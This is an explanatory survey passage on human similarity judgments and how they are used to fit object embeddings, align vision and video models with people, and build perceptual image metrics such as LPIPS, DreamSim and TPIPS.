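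Adaptive methods are especially vulnerable to human error. One wrong answer early in a sorting procedure puts an object in the wrong half of the list, and it stays there unless the algorithm rechecks earlier answers. The questions that seem most informative also tend to be close calls, on which people disagree most. Adaptively chosen questions are also not a random sample, so accuracy on them doesn't estimate accuracy on questions in general. A study that uses them for training needs a separate random set for testing.

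## Everyday objects: millions of odd-one-out choices

In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) publicly released 4.70 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. The questions were random and covered the 1,854 everyday objects in THINGS, a database of photographs of nameable things in American English. Researchers first used the choices to find out which properties people rely on when they compare objects, and later to retrain vision models.

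### Collecting the choices

Zheng and colleagues analysed the first 1.45 million choices, made by workers they recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each choice, a worker saw unlabelled photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. Each object had only one photograph. Zheng and colleagues excluded workers who answered unusually fast, gave empty responses or showed a systematic bias, which removed 8.65% of the answers.

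Even the full collection covers less than half a percent of the possible triplets, but more answers would probably add little to predictions about random ones. When Hebart and colleagues refitted the embedding to 4.10 million choices, its accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.6% for the version fitted to the smaller collection. The extra data helped with finer distinctions, such as those between two animals or two vehicles. Predictions of similarity ratings within a category improved for seven of the eight datasets they tried.

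Hebart and colleagues twice estimated the ceiling for predicting what people in general will choose, at 68.7% and 67.7%, so the embedding is only about four points below it. They also repeated some questions to the same person and put the ceiling for predicting an individual's choices at 86.3%. This is probably too high, because the repetitions came only 16 to 20 questions later and people may have remembered their answers. Still, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, which a single distance function for everyone can't capture, however many answers it is trained on.

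### Fitting a sparse embedding

The method of Zheng and colleagues, SPoSE, gives each object a list of numbers that can't be negative and are mostly close to zero. It works as follows:

1. Each object starts with 90 random non-negative numbers.
2. For each triplet, the model takes the dot product of each pair of lists as their similarity, and the softmax turns the three similarities into choice probabilities.
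3. An optimiser adjusts all the numbers to minimise −Σ log P + λ Σ x. The first sum runs over the choices people made and the second over all the coordinates of all the objects. A larger λ pushes more coordinates towards zero.
4. The researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that best predicts choices left out of the fitting.
5. They delete dimensions in which nearly every object has a value close to zero. This left 49 of the original 90.

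The penalty also merges dimensions that duplicate each other. Suppose two dimensions are identical and two objects have a value of 1 on both. The dimensions add 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the objects' similarity. A single dimension with values of about 1.41 adds the same amount, but the penalty for each object falls from 2 to about 1.41. A penalty on the squares of the values would be 2 in both cases, so it would not favour merging the dimensions.

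Rotating an ordinary embedding doesn't change any distances, so its axes have no particular meaning. Here most rotations would produce negative numbers or a larger penalty, so the axes are much less arbitrary and researchers can try to interpret them one at a time.

An embedding of this kind can reproduce some effects of context. Suppose tomato has the values (1, 0) on the dimensions "food" and "drink", milk and wine both have (1, 1), and table has (0, 0). In the triplet of tomato, milk and table, tomato and milk have a similarity of 1 and the other two pairs have 0, so the model pairs tomato with milk 58% of the time. If wine replaces table, milk and wine have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have 1. The values for tomato and milk are unchanged, but the model now pairs them only 21% of the time.

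VICE, a later method by Muttenthaler and colleagues, addresses two weaknesses of SPoSE. SPoSE's penalty shrinks large, important values along with small ones, and its threshold for deleting dimensions is arbitrary. VICE assumes that each value comes from either a narrow bell curve around zero or a wide one, which allows large values to stay large. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects each have at least a 95% probability of a value above zero on it.

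### What the dimensions mean

To interpret the 49 dimensions, Zheng and colleagues tried to predict them from 5,929 properties that participants in an earlier study had listed for objects, such as "made of metal" or "is red". The median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58. Some dimensions stood for categories, including animals, food, clothes and furniture, and others for materials such as wood and metal or purely visual properties such as redness. The median object had non-zero values on 14 dimensions.

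With the larger collection, the number of dimensions rose to 66, close to what Hebart and colleagues had predicted by extrapolation. Some new dimensions came from splitting old ones. For instance, "plant-related" and "green" became separate, and desserts got their own dimension alongside the one for food.

The dimensions vary somewhat from one fit to another. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the fit 11 times from other random starting points, they obtained between 47 and 50 dimensions, and on average only about 39 matched closely between any two fits. An individual dimension may therefore depend partly on the starting point, even if the similarities as a whole are reliable.

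Zheng and colleagues tested those similarities on 48 objects from 48 different categories. They refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of these objects, then asked people about every possible triplet of the 48. The model predicted 59.2% of the answers correctly, but its similarities correlated with the human ones at 0.90. The correlation is higher because the human similarity of each pair is averaged over many triplets, which cancels out much of the noise in single answers.

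The embedding is much weaker within categories. Zheng and colleagues checked whether it placed typical members of a category, such as robins among birds, nearer to the category's centre. It did so fairly well for weapons and vehicles, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.67, but for animals the correlation was −0.14, not significantly different from zero. Random triplets rarely contain three animals, so they provide little information about how animals differ.

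Another limit is that each object has only one position. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives the example of an apple that may have been red in the original photograph but is green in another. The researchers therefore used a neural network to predict the 66 dimensions for each photograph.

### A linear map on frozen features

Vision models organise objects differently from people. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the internal features of an image classifier called VGG-16. They then fitted an embedding to these choices with the same method they used for people. The network's embedding had 70 dimensions and the human one had 68. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning,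 while the network's more often concerned appearance or combined appearance and meaning.

The difference varies between networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 vision models and found that those that shared more dimensions with other models also predicted human similarity judgments better.

The simplest way to bring a model closer to human judgments is to freeze its weights and fit a linear map W that transforms its output features. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues did this with the THINGS choices in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), and compared three ways of constraining the map.

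The naive version minimises

L_human + λ‖W‖²

where L_human is the average −log P of people's choices and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. This penalty can damage the features. Suppose one feature distinguishes breeds of dog and none of the human choices depend on it. Setting its weight to zero then reduces the penalty at no cost, and the model can no longer tell the breeds apart.

The global version replaces the penalty with λ‖W − aI‖², where I is the identity matrix and a is the average of the diagonal entries of W. Features that don't affect the human choices then keep a weight near a instead of shrinking toward zero.

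The third version, gLocal, also protects each picture's neighbourhood. For every picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it turns the similarities to all the other pictures into shares that add up to 1. It does this before and after the map and penalises any difference between the two sets of shares. The full objective is

(1 − α) L_human + α L_local + λ‖W − aI‖²

where α sets the balance between agreeing with people and preserving the original neighbourhoods.

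Muttenthaler and colleagues then checked how often a picture's nearest neighbour stayed the same after the map was applied. It did for 12.2% of pictures with the naive version, 73.7% with the global version and 76.3% with gLocal. Replacing the naive penalty with the global one, λ‖W − aI‖², therefore preserved most of the local structure, and gLocal's extra term added less than three percentage points.

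The naive map made the features worse for learning new categories from a few examples and for detecting pictures that don't belong to a category. The gLocal map made them better for both tasks, and it agreed with people only marginally less than the naive map did on four sets of similarity judgments. So the metric that best fits human choices isn't necessarily the most useful, particularly if those choices leave out distinctions that a later task needs.

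### AligNet: a fitted model labels more triplets

A linear map can only reweight and recombine features that a network already has. Changing the network itself takes far more training data than people can provide. The solution in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, called AligNet, is to fit one model to human choices and use it to label triplets for others:

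1. The researchers fit a linear map to a large vision model using the THINGS choices. This teacher reached 61.7% accuracy, against a human ceiling that they put at 66.7%.
2. They group ImageNet pictures into clusters according to the teacher's features and use the clusters to draw triplets. Often two of the pictures are closely related and the third is not.
3. For each triplet, the teacher provides a probability for each of the three possible choices, for example 60%, 30% and 10%.
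4. Another vision model, the student, trains until its own probabilities match. The loss is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's.

The probabilities contain more information than a single answer because they also show which triplets are close calls. But the student also learns the teacher's errors, so the results need to be tested on new human answers. The researchers collected these answers in a dataset called Levels, which has three kinds of question. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most accurate model.

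| Pictures in the triplet | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| All from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Some models scored above the agreement between people, which is possible because the correct answer was whatever the majority chose.

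The gains were largest for broad categories, which are also what the random THINGS triplets mostly test. They were smaller where a model was already good. DINOv1, a model trained without labels, started with the best score on questions within a category, 62.9%, and had the same score after training. The best image classifier stayed at about 93% on the third kind of question.

AligNet also made the models' uncertainty more like people's, as measured by how long people took over each triplet. On broad categories, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and these response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before training to between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards.

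The researchers next tested the students on ordinary image classification. With only one labelled picture per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Some gains were large. On a dataset of pets, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate. All the models also did better on BREEDS, which tests whether a model that has learned a category from some of its subtypes recognises others. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

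These figures compare each student with itself before training, so they combine the effect of the human choices with the effect of learning from a strong teacher. The two effects are hard to separate, but the results on Levels show that the students moved towards human judgments.

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) extends this line of work to language models that also process images, using object dimensions that SPoSE derived from odd-one-out choices.

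### Social videos

People comparing videos may consider how the people in them interact, which a photograph of an object can't show. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025, revised 2026) collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgments on 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. The 245 participants came from an American university's research platform and were 19.5 years old on average. Garcia and Isik asked them to focus on what the people in the clips were doing.

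An algorithm kept choosing triplets with as many new pairs as possible, rather than drawing them purely at random, until every pair of clips had appeared together at least once. There are 31,125 pairs and each triplet contains three, so at least 10,375 triplets are necessary, and the algorithm used 10,780.

Garcia and Isik trained video models with two objectives at once. The first is the triplet hinge loss with a margin of 0.2. The second compares the model's distances among 24 clips with a table of human distances, based on how often people kept each pair together. The combined loss is

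L = 0.7 · L_triplet − β · corr(D_model, D_human)

where corr is the correlation between the two sets of distances and β rises from 0.3 to 0.7 during training. The second term applies only six times in each pass through the data. Unlike a single triplet answer, the frequencies in the table also contain information about the relative sizes of distances.

Training used 200 clips and testing used the other 50. In the table, R² is the squared rank correlation between the model's distances and the human ones. Noise in the human data limits R² to about 0.213.

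| Model | R² before | R² after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 | 0.172 | 60.1% | 71.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 | 0.165 | 63.9% | 70.7% |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 | 63.6% | 74.5% |
| CLIP | 0.127 | 0.156 | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 | 66.8% | 64.6% |

CLIP and VideoMAE became slightly less accurate on triplets, even though their overall distances moved closer to the human ones. The test set has only 368 triplets, so these drops of about six and eight correct answers could be due to chance.

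Most of the improvement came from the triplet loss. On its own, it gave V-JEPA 2.1 an R² of 0.158, compared with 0.131 for the matrix term alone and 0.165 for both. When Garcia and Isik replaced the human judgments with a language model's similarity scores for written captions of the clips, the R² was only 0.123, which suggests that people use visual information that the captions lack.

Training on human judgments also helped V-JEPA 2.1 with very different videos. Garcia and Isik froze the trained model and used its features to train a simple classifier to tell friendly, neutral and hostile interactions apart in animations of moving geometric shapes. The classifier's accuracy was 81%, up from 55% with features from before that training. Accuracy at recognising ordinary actions rose from 78.2% to 80.3% for V-JEPA 2.1 and stayed at about 95.7% for TimeSformer.

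### A fourth picture as context

All these models give two items the same similarity regardless of what other items are shown. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) lets the similarity depend on a fourth picture, the context. In one example, the three pictures to choose from show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, people choose the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals.

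Their similarity between pictures i and j in context c is

s(i, j | c) = (B_c x_i) · (B_c x_j)

where x_i and x_j are the pictures' features and B_c is a table of numbers that a small network computes from the context picture. B_c reduces the 768 features to 16 or 32 combinations, so each context emphasises different properties. The table below compares the original features, a version with a learned map that ignores the context, and the full model.

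| Model | Original features | Map without context | Map with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added 7 to 10 points in every case. The first column is also an independent test of AligNet, which raised all three models' accuracy on human choices not used in its training.

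However, the odd-one-out choices were inferred from a different task. Participants saw a query picture surrounded by eight others and selected the two most like the query. Born and colleagues grouped those two with one of the rejected pictures, labelled the rejected picture the odd one out and treated the query as the context. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the two selected pictures are more like each other than like the rejected one. That assumption could fail, because a dog and a cart might resemble the query for different reasons.

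The construction also puts the models without context at a disadvantage, because they never receive the query that participants compared every picture with. A single fixed distance could in principle reproduce the original choices by measuring how far each picture is from the query. The results therefore show that the query helps predict the choices, but they don't prove that a fixed distance is inadequate. Stronger evidence would be a set of answers that no fixed distance can satisfy, such as the circular pattern described earlier, or the same triplet shown to people with different context pictures.

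Even so, a fixed distance is an average over the contexts in which people made their judgments. In THINGS the context was a random third object, which makes the distance suitable for comparing everyday objects in general. An algorithm choosing among several chairs would be using the distance in a context that people rarely judged. A context-dependent similarity could help, and it needn't complicate the optimisation, because fixing the context also fixes B_c, and the similarity again comes from an ordinary embedding. The designer then has to decide which context is right.

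### Replacing people with a generative model

Marjieh and colleagues propose a way to train an embedding without collecting human similarity judgments. They start from a generative model, a description of how items come about: nature first picks a category and then produces an item from it. Two items are similar if they probably came from the same category. The exact measure, generative similarity, is

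s(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁, x₂ | same category) / p(x₁, x₂ | categories drawn independently)

For example, suppose there are two equally common categories of fruit. In the first, 90% of fruits are red and the rest are green, and in the second the proportions are reversed. Two fruits from the same category are both red with probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41. If each fruit's category is drawn independently, the probability is 0.25. The similarity of two red fruits is therefore 0.41 / 0.25 = 1.64. For a red and a green fruit, it is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

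An encoder can learn to match these values directly. If they are too hard to compute, the generative model can instead produce unlimited triplets, each with two items from one category and a third from another. The encoder then trains on these with the usual triplet loss.

Marjieh and colleagues tested the idea on four-sided shapes, described by whether they had right angles, parallel sides, equal sides and equal angles. People find it easier to spot a deformed shape among regular shapes, such as squares, than among irregular ones. A vision network trained with generative similarity showed the same effect, with a correlation of 0.88 between irregularity and errors across 11 types of shape. When the network was trained to classify the shapes instead, the correlation was 0.47, which was not statistically significant. A third network, trained to match rotated, cropped and blurred copies of the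 same image, showed no such effect, although it made far fewer errors than the others.

In a second experiment, the categories were geometric figures that a short program draws with lines and circles, and the similarity of two figures depended on how much of their programs they shared. The resulting network recognised new kinds of figure better than two networks trained with other contrastive objectives, but not as well as people.

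In the third experiment, which is closest to the THINGS work, Marjieh and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. The network predicted the human choices in Levels better than networks trained to group pictures by class or to match altered copies of the same picture. They did not compare it with AligNet, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the hierarchy can work as well as training on human judgments.

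The method requires someone to write down the right generative model in advance. For four-sided shapes, earlier research had already identified the geometric properties that matter to people. For everyday objects, a hierarchy of nouns records that a tomato is a fruit, but not that it is red like a lipstick. Redness is one of the dimensions that Zheng and colleagues recovered from people's choices without specifying properties beforehand. A generative model can supply any number of labels, but only for the kinds of similarity its designer thought of, and checking for omissions still takes human judgments.

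## DreamSim: a metric for how alike two pictures look

The choices in THINGS compare different kinds of object, with one photograph for each, so they are little help in judging how alike two pictures of the same kind of object look. That matters when compressing photographs or checking an image generator's output against a target. DreamSim, a 2023 metric, is meant for such comparisons.

### From pixels to network features

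The simplest measures compare two pictures pixel by pixel. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. Both treat each pixel as independent of its neighbours. Suppose a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, coded as 0 and 1. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. Replacing the picture with plain mid-grey changes every value by ½, so the error is 0.25. The grey picture therefore counts as the closer match, although almost any viewer would choose the shifted stripes. SSIM, a measure from 2004, compares small patches instead of single pixels, but its designers did not intend it for pictures whose parts have moved.

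In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human triplet judgments in a dataset called BAPPS. For each judgment, a person saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and chose which of two distorted versions was closer to it. The distortions included blur, noise, shifts and compression, as well as flaws typical of the output of 96 small neural networks. Some test patches came from real programs that sharpen, colourise or interpolate pictures. The patches were small partly to stop people from comparing what the pictures showed.

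Their metric, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), feeds two patches into a network that already classifies photographs. At each position in several layers, the network produces a list of numbers, which LPIPS scales to length 1. The distance is

D = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖a_l ⊙ (y_lp − y′_lp)‖²

where l runs over the layers, p runs over the N_l positions in a layer, and y and y′ are the lists for the two patches. The symbol ⊙ means that each difference is multiplied by its own weight in a_l. In the standard version, human judgments determine only these weights, 1,472 of them for the network VGG.

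Even with all weights equal, three such networks agreed with between 67.0% and 68.9% of human answers, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance and 63.1% for SSIM. Zhang and colleagues put human consistency at 73.9%, but their formula overstates it by counting each person as agreeing with themselves. If four of five people choose one patch and the fifth chooses the other, the formula gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, although only six of the ten pairs of different people agree. Counting only pairs of different people lowers 73.9% to about 67%, so the networks already predicted a person's answer about as well as another person's answer would. They could still improve, because always picking the majority answer would score 80% in the example.

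Fitting the weights improved the metric by 0.3 to 1.5 points on the output of real programs. Retraining the whole network helped more on the kinds of distortion used in training, but Zhang and colleagues found that it made the metric worse on that output.

LPIPS also learns from 64×64-pixel patches, which seldom show that a dog has turned its head or that a chair has moved across the room, so it can learn little about such changes.

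### Triplets on which people agree

For *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted whole pictures that share a subject but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour or the number of objects, so they generated them with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text. They made each triplet from one prompt, "An image of a" followed by a category, such as a flower, a dish or a type of room. One picture served as the reference and the other two as the options.

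DreamSim also aimed to collect judgments that people make automatically and agree on. It started with 100,000 triplets, ran ten rounds of questions on Mechanical Turk, and dropped each triplet as soon as two answers about it conflicted.

| After round | Triplets left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 81,096 |
| 4 | 51,689 |
| 6 | 37,809 |
| 8 | 25,079 |
| 10 | 20,019 |

About a fifth of the workers failed at least one check question, in which one option was identical to the reference. Fu and colleagues discarded every answer from these workers, so the surviving triplets have about seven valid votes each instead of ten, and none has fewer than six. In total, the workers saw 477,964 triplets, about 24 for each one that survived, and earned $4,780.

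The resulting NIGHTS dataset has 15,941 triplets for training, 1,958 for choosing settings and 2,120 for testing. As a check, Fu and colleagues flashed pictures for half a second each and asked other workers whether two of them were identical. Metrics that predicted the triplet answers well tended to do the same for these answers, so the results don't depend on a single way of asking.

### Three encoders and a hinge loss

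DreamSim joins the outputs of three pretrained encoders, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, into one vector. DINO learned from pictures without labels, while CLIP and OpenCLIP learned to match pictures with captions. The distance D between two pictures is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine ignores the vectors' lengths, so every picture in effect lies on a sphere. This fixes the scale of the distances, which triplet answers do not determine.

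Training uses the triplet hinge loss with a margin of 0.05. About 16,000 triplets are few for networks of this size, so Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a 768 by 768 table of weights, the correction is the product of two thin tables with 768 × 16 numbers each, which leaves 24,576 numbers to learn instead of 589,824. In each encoder, LoRA trained about 0.67% of the parameters and worked better than retraining all of them.

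The table shows agreement with people on the test triplets, where guessing gives 50%.

| Metric | Before tuning | After tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 57.1% | – |
| LPIPS | 70.7% | – |
| CLIP | 83.1% | 93.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| DINO | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| All three encoders (DreamSim) | 90.8% | 96.2% |

Most of the improvement over LPIPS came from the encoders themselves, before they were trained on any NIGHTS judgments. Combining them mattered less, since the full ensemble's lead over a tuned OpenCLIP is smaller than the variation between the ensemble's five training runs, which scored between 95.1% and 96.3%. The tuning method made more difference than combining the encoders. Adding a small network on top of the unchanged ensemble reached only 93.4%.

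### What the metric weighs most

To see which attributes affect DreamSim's choices, Fu and colleagues altered the triplets and counted how often its choice changed. Mirroring the reference picture had the least effect. Removing colour, shading or structure changed more choices, and replacing the main object with random noise changed more than replacing the background did.

They also checked how often a simple measure of one attribute leads to the same choice as the full metric. The measures below compare only how much of each colour or brightness level two NIGHTS pictures contain.

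| Attribute compared | DreamSim | DINO | OpenCLIP | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the foreground | 71.7% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 60.6% |
| Colour of the background | 65.4% | 66.2% | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Brightness of the foreground | 63.1% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Brightness of the background | 59.3% | 59.5% | 58.8% | 56.8% |

Foreground colour is the best single predictor of DreamSim's choices on NIGHTS, perhaps partly because all three pictures in a triplet show the same kind of thing. On random photographs of everyday scenes, overall colour matched DreamSim's choices only 58.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for LPIPS. The area covered by each type of object matched DreamSim's choices 58.7% of the time and LPIPS's 53.8%, so DreamSim gives objects more weight than LPIPS does. DreamSim also takes the background into account, as the area covered by each type of background, such as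 sky or grass, matched its choices 59.5% of the time. Fu and colleagues note that people may weigh these attributes differently from the metric.

### Other datasets and tasks

Tuning on NIGHTS improved agreement with the BAPPS judgments to about the level of LPIPS, even though NIGHTS contains no deliberately blurred or noisy patches. On two datasets of people's quality ratings for distorted pictures, tuning raised the rank correlation with those ratings from 0.757 to 0.814 and from 0.812 to 0.868. LPIPS still scored slightly higher, at 0.838 and 0.883.

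Tuning lowered agreement with human judgements on THINGS. Fu and colleagues suggest that people focus on appearance rather than category when they judge automatically. A simpler explanation is that all three pictures in each NIGHTS triplet come from the same category, so the workers could not choose by category and the tuning did not encourage the encoders to preserve category information.

DreamSim did well at finding similar pictures in large collections. When people compared the results of five metrics on a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, they picked DreamSim's 36.8% of the time and OpenCLIP's, the next best, 28.7%. Fu and colleagues also used DreamSim as a loss for reconstructing pictures, and the reconstructions kept the target's colours and shapes better than those made with the untuned encoders.

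Later studies have mostly supported DreamSim's use on generated pictures. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) tested metrics on computer-rendered views of scenes and found DreamSim less sensitive than PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS to changes that people can't see. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), a low DreamSim distance predicted when people would call an original scene and a generated one the same, while PSNR did not. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) checked whether metrics place two crops of one original texture closer together than an original and an imitation, and found that DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS.

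*What Comes Next?* (2026) used DreamSim to score illustrations that 32 system configurations generated for the next page of a story. Across configurations, average DreamSim distance had a correlation of −0.98 with CLIP similarity and −0.91 with three judges' image scores. The correlation with CLIP is weak evidence for DreamSim, because CLIP is one of its components. Both correlations use averages for whole systems, so DreamSim could still misjudge many individual pictures.

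### What the unanimity filter removes

NIGHTS leaves out four fifths of the original triplets because people disagreed about them. If 90% of people would choose the same picture, seven votes are unanimous 48% of the time. If 70% would, the chance is 8%, and for an even split it is under 2%. The remaining triplets are therefore mostly clear cases, and the human ceiling on them is close to 100%. DreamSim's 96.2% on NIGHTS can't be compared with the networks' 69% on BAPPS, which kept the close calls.

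In some of the discarded triplets, the differences were probably hard to see. In others, each option may have resembled the reference in a different way. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. If half the workers go by colour and half by shape, the triplet is discarded, and the evidence of how people weigh colour against shape is lost. DreamSim still returns a distance for such pictures, but its weighting comes from the original encoders and from triplets in which one difference was large enough for workers to agree. This trade-off can arise at every step of an optimisation, for instance when a picture can move closer to its target in pose only by moving further away in colour.

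The filter also removes lasting differences in how people judge similarity. *CLPIPS* (2026) argues that general metrics still do not fully match the judgments of particular users on particular tasks. It fine-tunes LPIPS on rankings by people who were trying to regenerate a picture from a prompt.

Fu and colleagues also left categories such as "man" and "baby" out of the prompts because Stable Diffusion tended to draw them badly, so fewer than 0.5% of the pictures contain a human face.

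### Similar in what respect?

The problem of the circle and the square is an example of an older objection. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that "A is similar to B" has no definite meaning until someone says in what respect. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner set out the reasoning in *Respects for Similarity* (1993). Any two things share any number of properties and differ in any number of others, so if sharing properties makes things similar, any two things are similar. The comparison is informative only if we restrict which properties count, and that restriction then provides all the explanation. A person told that John is like Bill may learn nothing until they hear that both are keen chess players.

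One reply is that perception supplies the restriction, so that "similar" is short for "similar to the human eye". Fu and colleagues in effect took this position by seeking judgments that are automatic and shared. Medin and colleagues accept that this would make similarity a workable concept, but find it too narrow. People who compare purely visual displays also respond to abstract relations, such as the left shape being larger and darker than the right one in both displays. Their judgments also depend on context. In a 1982 experiment, people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the context was pets than when they were given no context. Medin and colleagues conclude that similarity is flexible but not arbitrary, because the process of comparing two things determines which respects count.

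Another response is to specify the respect in which pictures are being compared. Born and colleagues did this indirectly, using a fourth picture as context. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) let the user describe it in words, such as "lighting" or "cat pose". They released their metric, TPIPS, in July 2026.

### A metric that takes the respect as input

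Wang and colleagues needed triplets in which the odd one out depends on the aspect being compared. A language model wrote three versions of a caption so that each picture would be the odd one out in some ways. For example, one golden retriever might be lying down, another sitting under an overcast sky and a third sitting in front of autumn trees. An image generator then drew the three versions, and a vision-language model, which processes both text and pictures, corrected the list of aspects to match the pictures.

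For each aspect, five people chose the odd one out or answered "can't tell". They also made one choice for overall similarity. The dataset has 24,342 triplets, about 257,000 triplet-aspect combinations, and just over a million votes.

The learned similarity s(A, B | c) depends on the aspect c. As in the work of Zheng and colleagues, a softmax over the three pairs turns the similarities into a probability for each possible choice, but here the model is trained to match the share of votes for each picture. If the votes split three to two, it learns to predict 60% and 40%, whereas the procedure behind NIGHTS would have discarded that triplet.

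Wang and colleagues used LoRA to tune several versions of a vision-language model with eight billion parameters. One version computes a separate embedding, or list of numbers, for each aspect of each picture. Another processes the two pictures together, which is slightly more accurate but means that embeddings can't be computed in advance for a large collection.

Agreement is the share of human votes that went to the picture the model chose, averaged over all questions. The first column of results covers the odd-one-out test, where guessing gives 33%. The other columns cover triplet judgments, where guessing gives 50%, on the output of 17 image-editing and 3D programs not used in training.

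| Metric | Odd one out | Edited photos | Composites | New views of a scene | 3D models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 62.2% | 69.4% | 96.9% | 65.9% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 63.7% | 67.0% | 96.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 67.0% | 73.8% | 96.8% | 71.3% |
| TPIPS, pictures separate | 64.1% | 71.2% | 72.1% | 96.6% | 80.0% |
| TPIPS, pictures together | 64.7% | 72.5% | 75.6% | 96.6% | 81.2% |

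LPIPS and DreamSim can't take the aspect as input, so their low scores in the first column mainly show that a single distance can't measure similarity in several aspects. The fairer comparison is with the same vision-language model before tuning, which received the aspect and scored 58.3%. Tuning on the human votes therefore added about six points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.4% when it rated the pictures two at a time, and 62.0% when it was given all three at once, as the human raters were.

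A fifth of the training set, roughly 190,000 votes, was enough to produce most of the gain, bringing the separate version to 62.8%. The LPIPS approach, which leaves the network unchanged and learns only weights for its features, reached 45.6%.

Wang and colleagues report 67.5% human consensus on the odd-one-out test, but they calculate it the same way as Zhang and colleagues. With between four and five votes per question, that means two different people agree a little under 60% of the time. TPIPS exceeds that lower figure because it can aim for the majority answer. The figure also shows that people often disagree even when told in what respect to compare the pictures. "Lighting" may refer to brightness, warmth or the direction of the shadows, so Goodman's question applies again to the aspect itself.

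TPIPS can still measure overall similarity, although it was not trained on BAPPS or NIGHTS. It agreed with 67.3% of BAPPS votes, compared with 68.3% for DreamSim and 68.4% for LPIPS. It also agreed with 94.0% of NIGHTS answers.

It doesn't separate aspects completely. When Wang and colleagues asked about the number of objects and used two ducks as the reference, other pairs of ducks scored higher than pairs of different objects. An optimiser meant to match only the number might therefore also make its objects more duck-like.

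Someone who wants a picture to match one reference in subject and another in colour can add the two scores, as Wang and colleagues do when searching an art collection. The user has to choose the weights, because votes on single aspects can't show how much a mismatch in subject should matter relative to a mismatch in colour.

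## Optimising images and sound against a learned metric

LPIPS and DreamSim predict which of two pictures people will find closer to a reference. Such a metric can also be the training loss for a program that repairs blurred photographs, which then learns to produce the picture the metric places nearest to the sharp original. This is a harder test of the metric, because the program can produce far more pictures than people have compared.

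### How the gradient reaches the image

Suppose a network f turns a damaged picture y into a repaired picture f(y), and x is the undamaged original. The loss is D(f(y), x). Each training step works as follows:

1. The network f produces a repaired picture.
2. The metric compares it with the original and returns a distance.
3. Working backwards through the metric's layers with the chain rule, the software calculates how much the distance would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
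4. The same calculation continues back through f, and the optimiser adjusts the weights of f to reduce the distance.

The metric's own weights stay fixed, since training could otherwise reduce the loss by collapsing the metric. The original is needed only during training.

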